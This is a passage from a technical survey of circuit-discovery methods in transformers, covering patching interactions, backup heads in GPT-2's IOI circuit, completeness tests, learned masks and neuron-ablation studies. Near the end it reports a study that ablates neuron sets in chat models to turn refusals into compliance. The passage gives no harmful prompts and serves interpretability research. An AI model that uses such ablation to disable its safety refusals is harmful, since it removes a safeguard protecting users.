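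The heads early in the circuit show the opposite pattern. Induction head 5.5 has a PIE of 0.020 and an NIE of 1.082. S-inhibition head 8.6 has the highest NIE of all, 1.214, but a PIE of −0.021, which puts it 133rd. If an experimenter took the 26 highest-scoring heads from each ranking, the same size as the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped by hand, the result would be:

| Class | Heads in the circuit | Among the top 26 by NIE | Among the top 26 by PIE |
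|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Induction | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Previous token | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 19 | 14 |

The NIE misses heads at the end of the circuit, where several heads write the same answer. The PIE misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute these low PIEs to the corrupted prompts, which contain no repeated name for the heads to detect. The choice of names probably matters too. Restoring an early head can redirect the name movers' attention, but the corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so there is no "Mary" for them to copy. The restored output of a name mover already contains the answer. The near-zero PIEs of the early heads may therefore reflect the choice of prompts as much as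 the structure of the circuit.

Both rankings put the negative name movers last because these heads lower the logit difference. Ranking by absolute NIE would recover them, along with 9.6 and backup head 11.2, since the four most negative heads all belong to the circuit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, however, ranking by signed NIE produced better circuits than ranking by absolute NIE, on average across models and tasks.

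The PIE also varies a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. With 1,000 pairs, the means are still precise, but a score from a handful of prompts could easily have the wrong sign.

### Patching several components at once

INT describes one component and its bypass. For a set of components C, the exact formula from Vaidvanathan and colleagues also includes interactions among the members. Write Y(C) for the output on the clean prompt after corrupting every member of C, and Y(∅) for the unmodified run. With each noising score split into PIE and INT, the formula is

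Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ PIE(M) + Σ INT(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first two sums run over the members of C and together equal the sum of their noising scores. The third runs over all subsets T with at least two members. The cross-component interaction of a subset is

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Y(R), summed over all R ⊆ T

This is, up to sign, the Möbius coefficient of the set function Y. In the proof, summing the terms over all subsets cancels everything except Y(C) and Y(∅).

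For two components, the definition becomes

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A and B) − Y(∅)

**INT has the same sign as the pairwise interaction I, but the pairwise xINT has the opposite sign.** Negative INT indicates that a component and its bypass are redundant, while negative xINT indicates that two components cooperate. The xINT values below keep the paper's sign.

The same formula applies to two groups if each group counts as one unit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues split the attention heads of GPT-2 small into the IOI circuit and everything else:

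| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head causes a drop of 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating the circuit alone. The separate drops for the circuit (4.75) and the heads outside it (1.44) sum to 6.19, so the xINT between the groups is −2.52 (−2.51 from the rounded figures). In the present-based convention this is +2.52, so the groups contribute more together than separately. The outside heads contribute 1.44 while the circuit is intact but 3.68 − 4.75 = −1.07 once it is ablated, so ablating them as well improves the output.

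*Slaying the Hydra* defines a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the heads' total effect that survives when only the circuit is intact, and its "kill" score as the share that disappears when only the circuit is patched. Here, faithfulness is (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68, or about 61%, while the kill score is 4.75/3.68, or about 129%. If effects were additive, the two scores would be equal. The 61% is not directly comparable with the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported, because they divided by the full model's logit difference.

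### Pairs of heads

The pairwise results for S-inhibition heads mostly match the known circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. All 36 pairs had negative xINT, as expected from an AND-like chain. The largest interaction was −0.503, between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5.

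All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive xINT, up to 0.630 for 8.6 and 10.7. These heads are not substitutes for each other, even though a positive value usually suggests redundancy. Ablating 10.7 alone raises the logit difference by 1.249, but ablating it after 8.6 raises the difference by only 1.249 − 0.630 = 0.619, so the negative name mover does less harm without the S-inhibition head. This is probably because the S-inhibition signal directs the negative name movers towards "Mary", as it does the name movers, and without it they no longer suppress her name specifically. The negative name mover depends on the S-inhibition head, as in an AND, but its effect on the output is negative, which reverses the sign of the interaction. The sign of xINT is therefore a safe guide to redundancy or synergy only when both components help with the task.

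The backup name movers are where INT is most tempting to misread. They seem to be the obvious explanation for the negative INT of the name movers, and five of the eight have negative INT themselves. If INT detected the backup relation, the backups with the most negative INT should become much more important after the ablation of the three name movers. Adding a head's NIE to its xINT with the name movers as a group gives its noising score in that situation, shown in the last column:

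| Backup head | INT | NIE, name movers intact | xINT with the three name movers | Noising score, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | −0.015 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.017 | 0.127 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.274 |
| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 0.009 | −0.015 |
| 10.2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.260 | 0.312 |
| 11.2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.596 | 0.237 |
| 11.9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.111 |
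| 9.7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.028 | 0.364 |

Head 10.10 has the most negative INT in the group, but its cross-interaction with the name movers is indistinguishable from zero. The values for 10.1 and 9.0 are tiny. Head 11.2 has almost no INT and by far the largest cross-interaction. It normally favours the wrong name, so ablating it alone improves performance, but ablating it after the name movers reduces performance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that the sign of a backup head's INT does not predict whether the head responds to the loss of the name movers.

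INT compares a clean bypass with one in which every earlier signal has changed, whereas this xINT changes only three heads. A head can also have a near-zero xINT and still be a backup. If several heads together replace the name movers, each may be dispensable while the others are intact, so testing one backup at a time would miss their joint contribution.

Pairwise interactions do not explain the INT of head 9.9 either. Its largest cross-interaction with any one backup is 0.146, about 6% of the size of its INT. The rest could come from many small interactions, from layer norm, or from heads that respond to how strongly the model already favours an answer. INT gives the total without dividing it among these sources.

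Measuring xINT on a second task, greater-than, led to a new hypothesis about its circuit. In this task, GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the output measure is the mean logit of the endings above 41 minus the mean logit of the rest. Hanna and colleagues mapped the circuit in 2023 and described its early MLPs largely as a chain. A pure chain should give negative xINT for every pair. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negative values for MLP 0 paired with each of MLPs 1, 2 and 3 (−0.286 to −0.391), and a weakly negative value for MLPs 1 and 3 (−0.039). But MLP 2 had positive values with both MLP 1 (0.216) and MLP 3 (0.134), which suggests that it partly duplicates what they do. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the output measure by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, while ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The signs were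 the same when the ablation used activations from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages. No one had previously ablated these MLPs in combination, so no independent result confirms the overlap.

### Nuisance or diagnostic

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against removing INT from the noising score and ranking by the "pure" effect, PIE. The group table supports them, because the PIE ranking contains fewer of the circuit's heads than the NIE ranking. They take their view from epidemiology. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) observed that statisticians often regard mediated interaction as a nuisance, and used three hypothetical examples to argue that it can be informative in its own right.

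INT also takes little compute to measure. For one prompt pair, measuring it for all 144 heads takes 288 patched runs and two baselines. Measuring xINT for every pair of heads would require another 10,296 runs, and larger subsets soon become impractical. INT is by definition the difference between the noising and denoising scores, so a nonzero INT always means that the two methods score a component differently.

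The stronger claim, that the sign and size of INT reveal a component's role, has less support. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe three patterns in the IOI circuit: negative INT for heads with substitutes, positive INT with a PIE near zero for heads that need a particular context, and positive INT with a negative PIE for heads that harm performance. The patterns match the published classes reasonably well, but anyone looking for them already knew those classes. Backup head 9.7 is an exception with positive INT, which makes sense because Wang and colleagues had found that it attends to the repeated name and writes against it, making it closer to an S-inhibition head than to a name mover. In an unmapped model, an experimenter would have only the INT value, and the backup results show how easily they could infer the wrong partner from it.

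Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They note that the IOI circuit has distinct groups of heads, that Wang and colleagues had already identified them through manual work and combined ablations, and that neither condition holds for an arbitrary model and task. They expect INT to mix several relationships and become hard to interpret when a function is spread over many components. They propose using INT to narrow a combinatorial search rather than replace it.

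Noising and denoising scores also differ outside IOI. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports patching results for 71 prompt pairs. Layer 24, the attention layer with the largest effect, had a noising score near 0.56 and a much lower denoising score, and layer 21 showed the same asymmetry. If the two scores share a scale, both layers have positive INT, like the early heads of the IOI circuit. But no one has established what these layers do in as much detail as for IOI, so the result shows that interactions occur elsewhere but does not test whether INT identifies roles.

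It is also unclear how much a large INT matters for finding circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* compares a ranking trained on sets of heads with a plain ranking by signed NIE, on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are averages over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits. With one fixed configuration per model, the set-based method averaged 0.65 for kill and 0.59 for faithfulness, against 0.64 and 0.59 for the plain ranking. On a measure that subtracts the damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks, the set-based method averaged 0.48 and the plain ranking 0.47, but the plain ranking had a lower worst case (0.12 against 0.21). Ignoring interactions made little difference to the average scores, even though GPT-2 small on IOI was one of the test cases.

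Interactions mattered more within the set-based method. Training on large sets first and then on smaller ones improved all three measures on all three models, compared with training on one head at a time. Blocking compensation directly, by holding all eligible downstream heads at their original values, helped less consistently. All three measures fell on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits became more specific to their task but less faithful, and removing them harmed the task less.

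## Ablating groups and combinations of components

An experimenter who suspects that components interact can ablate several of them in the same run. Testing every combination is rarely feasible, so each design below covers only some of them, and the choice of design determines which interactions the experiment can detect.

| Design | Procedure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
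| Pair | Run the model with both components, with each one alone and with neither | Whether the two back each other up or need each other | A third substitute: if three components are interchangeable, every pair has an interaction of 0 while the third is intact |
| Group | Ablate all members at once | The joint effect, including backups inside the group | Which members matter, and opposite effects that cancel |
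| Ranked removal | Score components singly, then remove them one after another | How many can go before the behaviour fails | Effects that would appear in a different order |
| Keeping a chosen set | Ablate everything else | Whether the set is enough | Backups outside the set |
| Worst-case search | Look for the subset whose removal does the most damage or best contradicts a claim | A counterexample | Harmful subsets that the search doesn't reach |

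### How the backup name movers came to light

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by ablating a group of heads with the same function. They had first used path patching with the logits as the target. Path patching replaces a head's activation with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes from that head to the target. All other heads keep their original activations, so no later head can compensate.

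The three name movers had the largest positive direct effects. Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers to check for copies they had missed, this time letting later heads recompute. This is the experiment in which the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated, heads that had contributed little before became the main contributors.

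Large direct effects combined with a small total effect imply that something downstream compensated. Besides the backups, the negative name movers also compensated by doing less harm after the ablation, and head 10.7 began to favour the right name. The 5% is therefore a net figure and doesn't mean that the backups replaced 95% of what the name movers had contributed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

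This experience led Wang and colleagues to define three tests for a circuit C in a model M. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C is ablated. One test, faithfulness, requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. For the 26-head circuit, this gap was 0.46 out of 3.56. For a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative name movers, it was 0.1, so the less complete circuit scores better on faithfulness.

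Completeness requires the circuit C and the model M to perform similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every subset K of C, the incompleteness score |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, where the backslash means "without". Suppose a model runs two identical chains, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough for the task. C₁ is a faithful circuit but an incomplete one, because setting K = C₁ leaves the circuit empty and it fails, while the model still succeeds through C₂.

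A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers.
- They ran a greedy search ten times. At each step, they sampled ten candidates from the circuit and added the best one to K. According to their description, the aim was to maximise the incompleteness score, but their printed algorithm picks the candidate whose removal most changes the circuit's own output.

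Random subsets and whole classes gave small scores for the full circuit and large ones for the naive circuit. The greedy search, which was the hardest test, found subsets with scores up to 3.09 for the full circuit, or 87% of the model's logit difference. It found similarly large scores for the naive circuit, so adding the backups brought no clear improvement on this test. One such subset is enough to refute completeness, though failing to find one would prove little.

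Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in some context. For each head h, there should be a subset K of the other heads such that |F(C \ (K ∪ {h})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Choosing K freely lets the experimenter remove a head's substitutes first, so redundant heads can pass. For most heads, Wang and colleagues used the other members of the same class as K. Their results also show what happens when a whole class is missing from the circuit:

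| Class removed from the circuit | Remaining logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Negative name movers | 4.07 |
| Name movers | 2.11 |
| Previous token heads | 1.31 |
| Induction heads | 0.97 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.60 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |

According to the faithfulness gap, the first row should be 3.10, so the values are best compared only with each other. They show that the induction and duplicate token heads can't fully replace each other, even though both signal the position of the repeated name.

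All 26 heads passed, but the test only required each head to change the output by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference for some K. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 changed it by only 0.04. The score is also an absolute value, so a head that lowers the logit difference can pass. Removing 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

### Removing components one after another

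The same data contain a cumulative removal of name movers and backups, with heads outside the circuit ablated throughout. Removing 9.9, 10.0, 9.6, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7 in that order gives

2.62 → 2.26 → 1.91 → 2.11 → 1.88 → 1.65 → 1.49 → 1.37 → 0.95 → 0.81

The largest drop, 0.42, comes from ablating head 11.2, even though removing it from the full model improves performance. A sequence like this needs only one run per step, but it measures each component in only one context. A different order could divide the same total drop among the components quite differently.

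Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, removed edges from published circuits in order of their individual effects, smallest first. They could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% in the IOI circuit without loss of faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, faithfulness sometimes rose again after falling, which they attribute to complex mechanisms such as the negative name movers. A procedure that stops at the first drop in faithfulness could therefore stop too early.

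Redundancy causes a different problem for ranked removal. A fixed ranking, such as EAP's, discards both members of an OR pair early, while rescoring after every step, as ACDC does, keeps one. *MechRL* (2026) replaces the fixed ranking with a policy trained to choose which edge of GPT-2 small to prune next. The policy is rewarded for faithfulness, but this reward doesn't penalise the loss of a backup. One policy trained on twelve behaviours also found a faithful circuit for a behaviour outside its training set.

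Shi and colleagues count an edge as unnecessary if the effect of removing it does not stand out from the effects of removing edges from random paths that they add to the circuit. The test removes one edge at a time, so it has no equivalent of Wang and colleagues' K. It can therefore count a backup connection as unnecessary when Wang and colleagues' definition would count it as necessary, so some of the 20% may be redundant rather than irrelevant.

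### Removing the whole circuit

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) object in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that randomly sampled subsets give an unreliable estimate of completeness. A rough calculation supports them. To reveal that the name movers have backups outside a circuit, the removed subset K should contain all three name movers but none of the four S-inhibition heads, which also guide the backups. A random subset has a 1 in 128 chance of meeting this condition, so ten draws have about a 7.5% chance of including one that does. Other subsets can still help, as the naive circuit shows, but a small sample can easily miss the most revealing ones.

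Yu and colleagues instead remove the whole circuit, a test that Chen and colleagues later used in their work on gates. If the circuit is complete, removing it should leave performance near chance. The test needs one ablation, but it covers only one subset in the original definition, K = C, where removing K empties the circuit and leaves only the rest of the model.

Removing a whole proposed circuit can fail to reveal a missing backup. Suppose a behaviour needs A together with either B or B′, and the circuit contains only A and B. The circuit is faithful, and removing it stops the behaviour because B′ can't work without A. The circuit therefore passes both tests even though it omits B′. Removing only B exposes the omission, because the circuit then fails while the full model still produces the behaviour using A and B′. The naive IOI circuit probably has this structure, since the name movers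 and their backups both depend on the S-inhibition heads.

Shi and colleagues developed a statistical test based on removing a circuit. If the circuit performs the whole task, the remaining network's scores should be independent of the full model's scores across inputs. They also tested equivalence, which requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often. They applied both tests, along with the minimality test, to two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in Python documentation.

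| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two) | Same output | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text counts the circuit as minimal, while an appendix reports that fewer than half its edges differ significantly from the reference edges. Passing the independence test means only that the test found no dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

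The circuits did better when compared with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But when Shi and colleagues used activations from corrupted prompts for IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, much like the comparison of 26 and 144 heads above. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

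### Learned masks

Learned masks turn the search over subsets into an optimisation problem. Each edge, head or weight gets a trainable number that determines its probability of staying in the circuit. During training, the program samples an on-off mask from these probabilities, runs the masked model, and adjusts the numbers by gradient descent. Rounding to 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so Yu and colleagues round in the forward pass but calculate gradients as if they had not. Each run tests a combination of components, so a learned mask can reveal that two components are jointly necessary even if removing either one alone has no effect.

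A typical objective combines faithfulness with a penalty for size. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) minimises

(1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ Σ L₀(mᵢ)

L_faith is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output distribution is from the model's. L_task is zero once the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a fixed margin. L₀(mᵢ) is the probability that component i stays in the circuit, so the sum is the circuit's expected size. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

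The size penalty is why learned masks keep only one member of an OR group. As a simplified example, take an OR pair that stays in the circuit with probabilities p and q. Let the loss be 1 when both are missing, plus λ for each component kept, with λ between 0 and 1. The expected loss is

(1 − p)(1 − q) + λ(p + q)

The slope of the expected loss with respect to p is λ − (1 − q). If q is above 1 − λ, the slope is positive and training lowers p. Once p is below 1 − λ, the slope with respect to q is negative and training raises q. One component ends up in the circuit and the other outside it, and a small difference in the starting values can decide which one stays. For an AND pair, the expected loss is 1 − pq + λ(p + q), and training keeps both components as long as p and q start above λ.

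The choice of edges can be arbitrary even when a circuit's scores are stable. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports an IOI circuit with 1.2% of the model's edges that matches the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. Size and faithfulness hardly varied with the initial masks, but circuits that match on both can still contain different edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for two circuits that both preserve task performance within a set tolerance but have little overlap.

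Yu and colleagues address redundancy by adding a completeness loss. In each training step, they also run the complement, which contains everything the mask has removed, and penalise it if its predictions differ from a uniform guess over the possible answers. In the OR example, let λ_c be the penalty for a complement that can still do the task. Keeping one component adds λ + λ_c to the total loss and keeping both adds 2λ, so training should keep both whenever λ_c is greater than λ. The completeness loss still doesn't protect B′ in the earlier example, because the complement already fails without A. Chen and colleagues address the same problem with a combined noising and denoising search.

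Yu and colleagues' method, DiscoGP, can mask edges alone or edges and weights together. They evaluated it on GPT-2 small with zero ablation, using IOI and grammatical agreement tasks such as choosing "themselves" over "herself":

| Accuracy (%) | IOI, circuit alone | IOI, rest of model | Agreement, circuit alone | Agreement, rest of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6 | 50.6 | 85.2 | 54.6 |
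| DiscoGP, edges | 100 | 57.5 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 100 | 49.2 | 98.0 | 26.0 |

The ACDC circuit for IOI passes the removal test but is no better than guessing on its own. Its edges appear to be needed together with edges outside the circuit, as in an AND. The change of procedure probably explains part of the circuit's poor performance, since ACDC selects edges by patching in corrupted activations rather than zeros. The agreement results show another problem with the removal test, which treats low accuracy in the rest of the model as evidence that the circuit is complete. If the choice is between two forms, 21% accuracy means the rest of the model picks the wrong one about four times out of five, so it still carries information about the task.

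### Parts that must be removable in any combination

Parameter decomposition applies group ablation to pieces of a network's weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction of the incoming activation and writes one direction of the output. The goal is to explain the model's output on any given input with only a few subcomponents.

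Each subcomponent has a causal importance between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the requirement that ablating any subset of the unimportant subcomponents, fully or partly, must not change the output. In coalition notation, v(S) must equal v(N) for every S that contains all the important subcomponents. Partial ablation extends this condition to subcomponents that are only partly removed.

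The requirement is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would appear unimportant if we tested only their joint ablation. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 3, so both count as important under the stricter requirement.

This requirement prevents unimportant parts from hiding effects that cancel, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation includes every backup. If A and B form an OR, declaring only A important satisfies the requirement, because the output is correct with A alone and with both. The penalty on importance then favors leaving B out.

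Training enforces the requirement by sampling, because the number of possible combinations is far too large:

1. A separate network predicts the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every token position.
2. The program multiplies each subcomponent by a mask value between g and 1. An importance of 1 leaves the subcomponent intact, while an importance of 0 allows any amount of ablation.
3. It draws some masks at random and finds others by gradient ascent, searching for permitted values that damage the output most.
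4. It penalises the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs, along with high importance values, so a subcomponent gets a high value only if removing it does harm.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used only random masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues added adversarial masks. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token position. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. Random masks raised it to 2.84, and keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised it to 2.94.

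Adversarial masks did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67 when all the weight matrices are set to zero. The any-combination property therefore holds approximately for random combinations but fails for the worst ones. Similarly, the IOI circuit passed with random subsets but failed with greedily chosen ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable. An adversary that can alter thousands of subcomponents may be adding up many tiny errors rather than finding a missing mechanism.

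### Grouping components by hypothesis

Without an automated search, an experimenter can reduce the number of combinations to test by grouping components in advance. The seven classes of IOI heads have 128 subsets, few enough to test them all. This works if the heads in each class have the same function and no informative subset contains only part of a class.

The greedy completeness search suggests this assumption fails even for the well-studied IOI circuit. One subset it found contains name movers 9.6 and 9.9 but not 10.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8 but not 5.9 or 6.9, and previous token head 2.2 but not 4.11. Removing whole classes of heads had given only small incompleteness scores and missed the discrepancies these mixed subsets exposed. Wang and colleagues could not explain the mixed subsets by the heads' known roles.

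A class can also include components that behave differently. Two of the backup name movers attend equally to both names and copy both, while head 11.2 favours the wrong name. Ablating all the backups together measures their net effect, which could be small even if individual heads have large effects in opposite directions.

Ablating a group of components is safer when the experimenter follows it with a new search. Wang and colleagues chose the name movers as a group, but after ablating them they measured every head again, not just the ones they expected to compensate. This revealed backup heads that their original hypothesis had not included.

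## How large measured interactions are

Several studies have ablated two or more components together and compared the resulting drop in performance with the sum of the drops from ablating each one alone. On this measure, backups look super-additive (the joint drop is larger than the sum), and components that depend on each other look sub-additive (the joint drop is smaller).

### Attention heads, singly and in bulk

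Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested how many attention heads two trained transformers need by zero-ablating heads in an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer and in BERT, a text encoder with 12. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The intact translation model scored 36.05. When they removed heads one at a time from its encoder's self-attention layers, only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those raised it. They concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model.

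They also removed all the heads in a layer except the best one. This had little effect in most layers, including all 12 in BERT. But doing it to the last encoder-decoder layer of the translation model lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU. Encoder-decoder layers give the model access to the source sentence while it generates the translation.

In the published scores for the first encoder layer, removing 15 heads together lowered BLEU by 1.31, while the effects of removing 15 heads one at a time sum to between −0.51 and +0.13 BLEU, depending on which head is kept. The sum is rough because most of the single effects are within noise, but the joint drop is larger than the sum, as it would be if heads backed each other up.

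Michel and colleagues then removed heads from the whole network in steps of 10%, starting with those to which the loss was least sensitive according to its gradient. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and about 40% of BERT's before performance fell sharply. Ordering the heads by their single-ablation effects gave worse results. Translation performance collapsed when they removed more than 60% of the encoder-decoder attention heads, but the BLEU score was still around 30 after they removed 80% of the heads in either kind of self-attention.

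### Learned features in a model of single cells

The largest count of joint effects comes from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features found by sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a combination of a few patterns out of thousands. The features were grouped into eight triplets, each with one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. Features in the same triplet usually had related biological labels, such as cell division.

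Kendiukhov ran all seven possible ablations of each triplet on 200 cells and measured how far they shifted features in layer 17. The measure was Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by a standard deviation. The ratio of joint to summed effects was

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

It averaged 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway. An earlier study by Kendiukhov found a median of 0.74 for 20 pairs. Of 5,000 cases in which a triplet had at least one significant effect on a target feature, 94.1% were sub-additive, 5.8% additive and 0.14% (seven cases) super-additive. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy without synergy and infers that the model has no logic gates that need several features of a pathway at once.

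In the causal sense used here, the ratios suggest nearly the opposite. These are the values that some simple structures would produce:

| Structure | Ratio for two features | Ratio for three features |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effects that add up | 1 | 1 |
| AND: all features needed | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Equal-sized effects that add up, one with the opposite sign | 0 | 1/3 |
| OR: any feature suffices | No limit, since single effects are 0 | No limit |

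An AND gate lowers the ratio, so a ratio below 1 can't rule one out. Even an imperfect backup raises the ratio. If a backup restores 70% of a main component's effect, the ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Finding only seven super-additive cases is therefore evidence that these features rarely back each other up. However, a filter requiring a significant single effect would have excluded cases of pure backup, where only the joint ablation has an effect.

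Several things besides AND gates could cause the sub-additivity here. The residual stream carries information forward, so a cell-division feature in layer 5 may be largely the same as the one in layer 0, and ablating both may remove the same signal twice. Saturation could also contribute, because the autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. One ablation may therefore switch a target off entirely and leave nothing for the next to remove. The formula also uses absolute values, so it counts opposing effects as sub-additive even when they add up exactly.

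The one triplet that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly below the same-pathway average. If the ratio measured shared pathway information, this triplet's value should have been closer to 1, though a single triplet is weak evidence.

Kendiukhov also reads the fall in the ratio from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triples as redundancy that deepens with each added feature. Pairwise interactions alone would produce a larger fall. If each single effect is 1, a pair ratio of 0.74 means a joint effect of 1.48, which is 0.52 less than the sum of 2. The three pairs in a triple would then reduce the total from 3 by 1.56 to 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. Under this simplification, the observed 0.59 implies a three-way interaction that partly offsets the pairwise ones.

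### Pairs of neurons

Neurons come closer to additivity. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ranked MLP neurons by their influence on refusals in chat models. Their output measure F is the mean logit of refusal openings such as "Sorry" minus that of compliant openings such as "Sure". For neurons i and j, they defined the violation of additivity as

ε = |ΔF_ij − ΔF_i − ΔF_j| / |ΔF_ij|

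They tested all 105 pairs of the top 15 neurons in each of four models:

| Model | Mean effect of one neuron | Mean ε, same layer | Mean ε, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the last two rows to noise, because the single effects are too small to measure reliably. The Qwen3-4B figures cover only pairs in which at least one neuron had an effect above 0.5. This filter favours low violations. For example, if one neuron changes F by 0.6 and the other by 0.01, an interaction as large as the weaker neuron's effect gives a violation of less than 2%.

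They also argue that neurons in the same layer must be exactly additive, since ablating one doesn't change the input to the other. This holds for what the neurons write to the residual stream, but not necessarily for the model's output. The low same-layer figure for Llama supports the weaker claim that neurons interact less when neither feeds the other.

Small pairwise violations can matter in a large group because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons. Suppose 50 neurons each change F by 0.1, and every pair has an interaction of 0.004, about 2% of its joint effect. If all the interactions have the same sign, the 1,225 pairs together contribute 4.9, almost as much as the 5.0 from the single effects.

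Liu and colleagues also tested whether such interactions accumulate. They ablated 184 pairs from the top 30 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs from the top 20 in Qwen3-4B, always pairing a neuron in an earlier layer with one in a later layer. For each of 16 prompts, they summed the interactions and compared the total with the "single-neuron deficit", apparently the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave unexplained. They found correlations of only 0.20 and 0.18 and concluded that the interactions are noise without a coherent direction.

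This evidence is weak. With 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.63. The test would also miss an interaction that is large but equal on every prompt. Even if pairwise interactions don't explain the deficit, higher-order ones might.

In the same study, the effects of larger groups of neurons on behaviour were far from additive. Liu and colleagues found a separate set of neurons for each of the first four tokens of a response and counted how many of 16 prompts led to compliance after ablation. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating one set produced 14 compliant responses and ablating each of the others produced none, but ablating all four together produced only 1. In a Qwen model, ablating the four sets separately produced 6, 1, 1 and 0 compliant responses, and ablating them together produced 15. Because compliance is a yes-or-no outcome, these counts can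 be non-additive even if the effects on the underlying logits add up.

### Heads and MLPs in different layers

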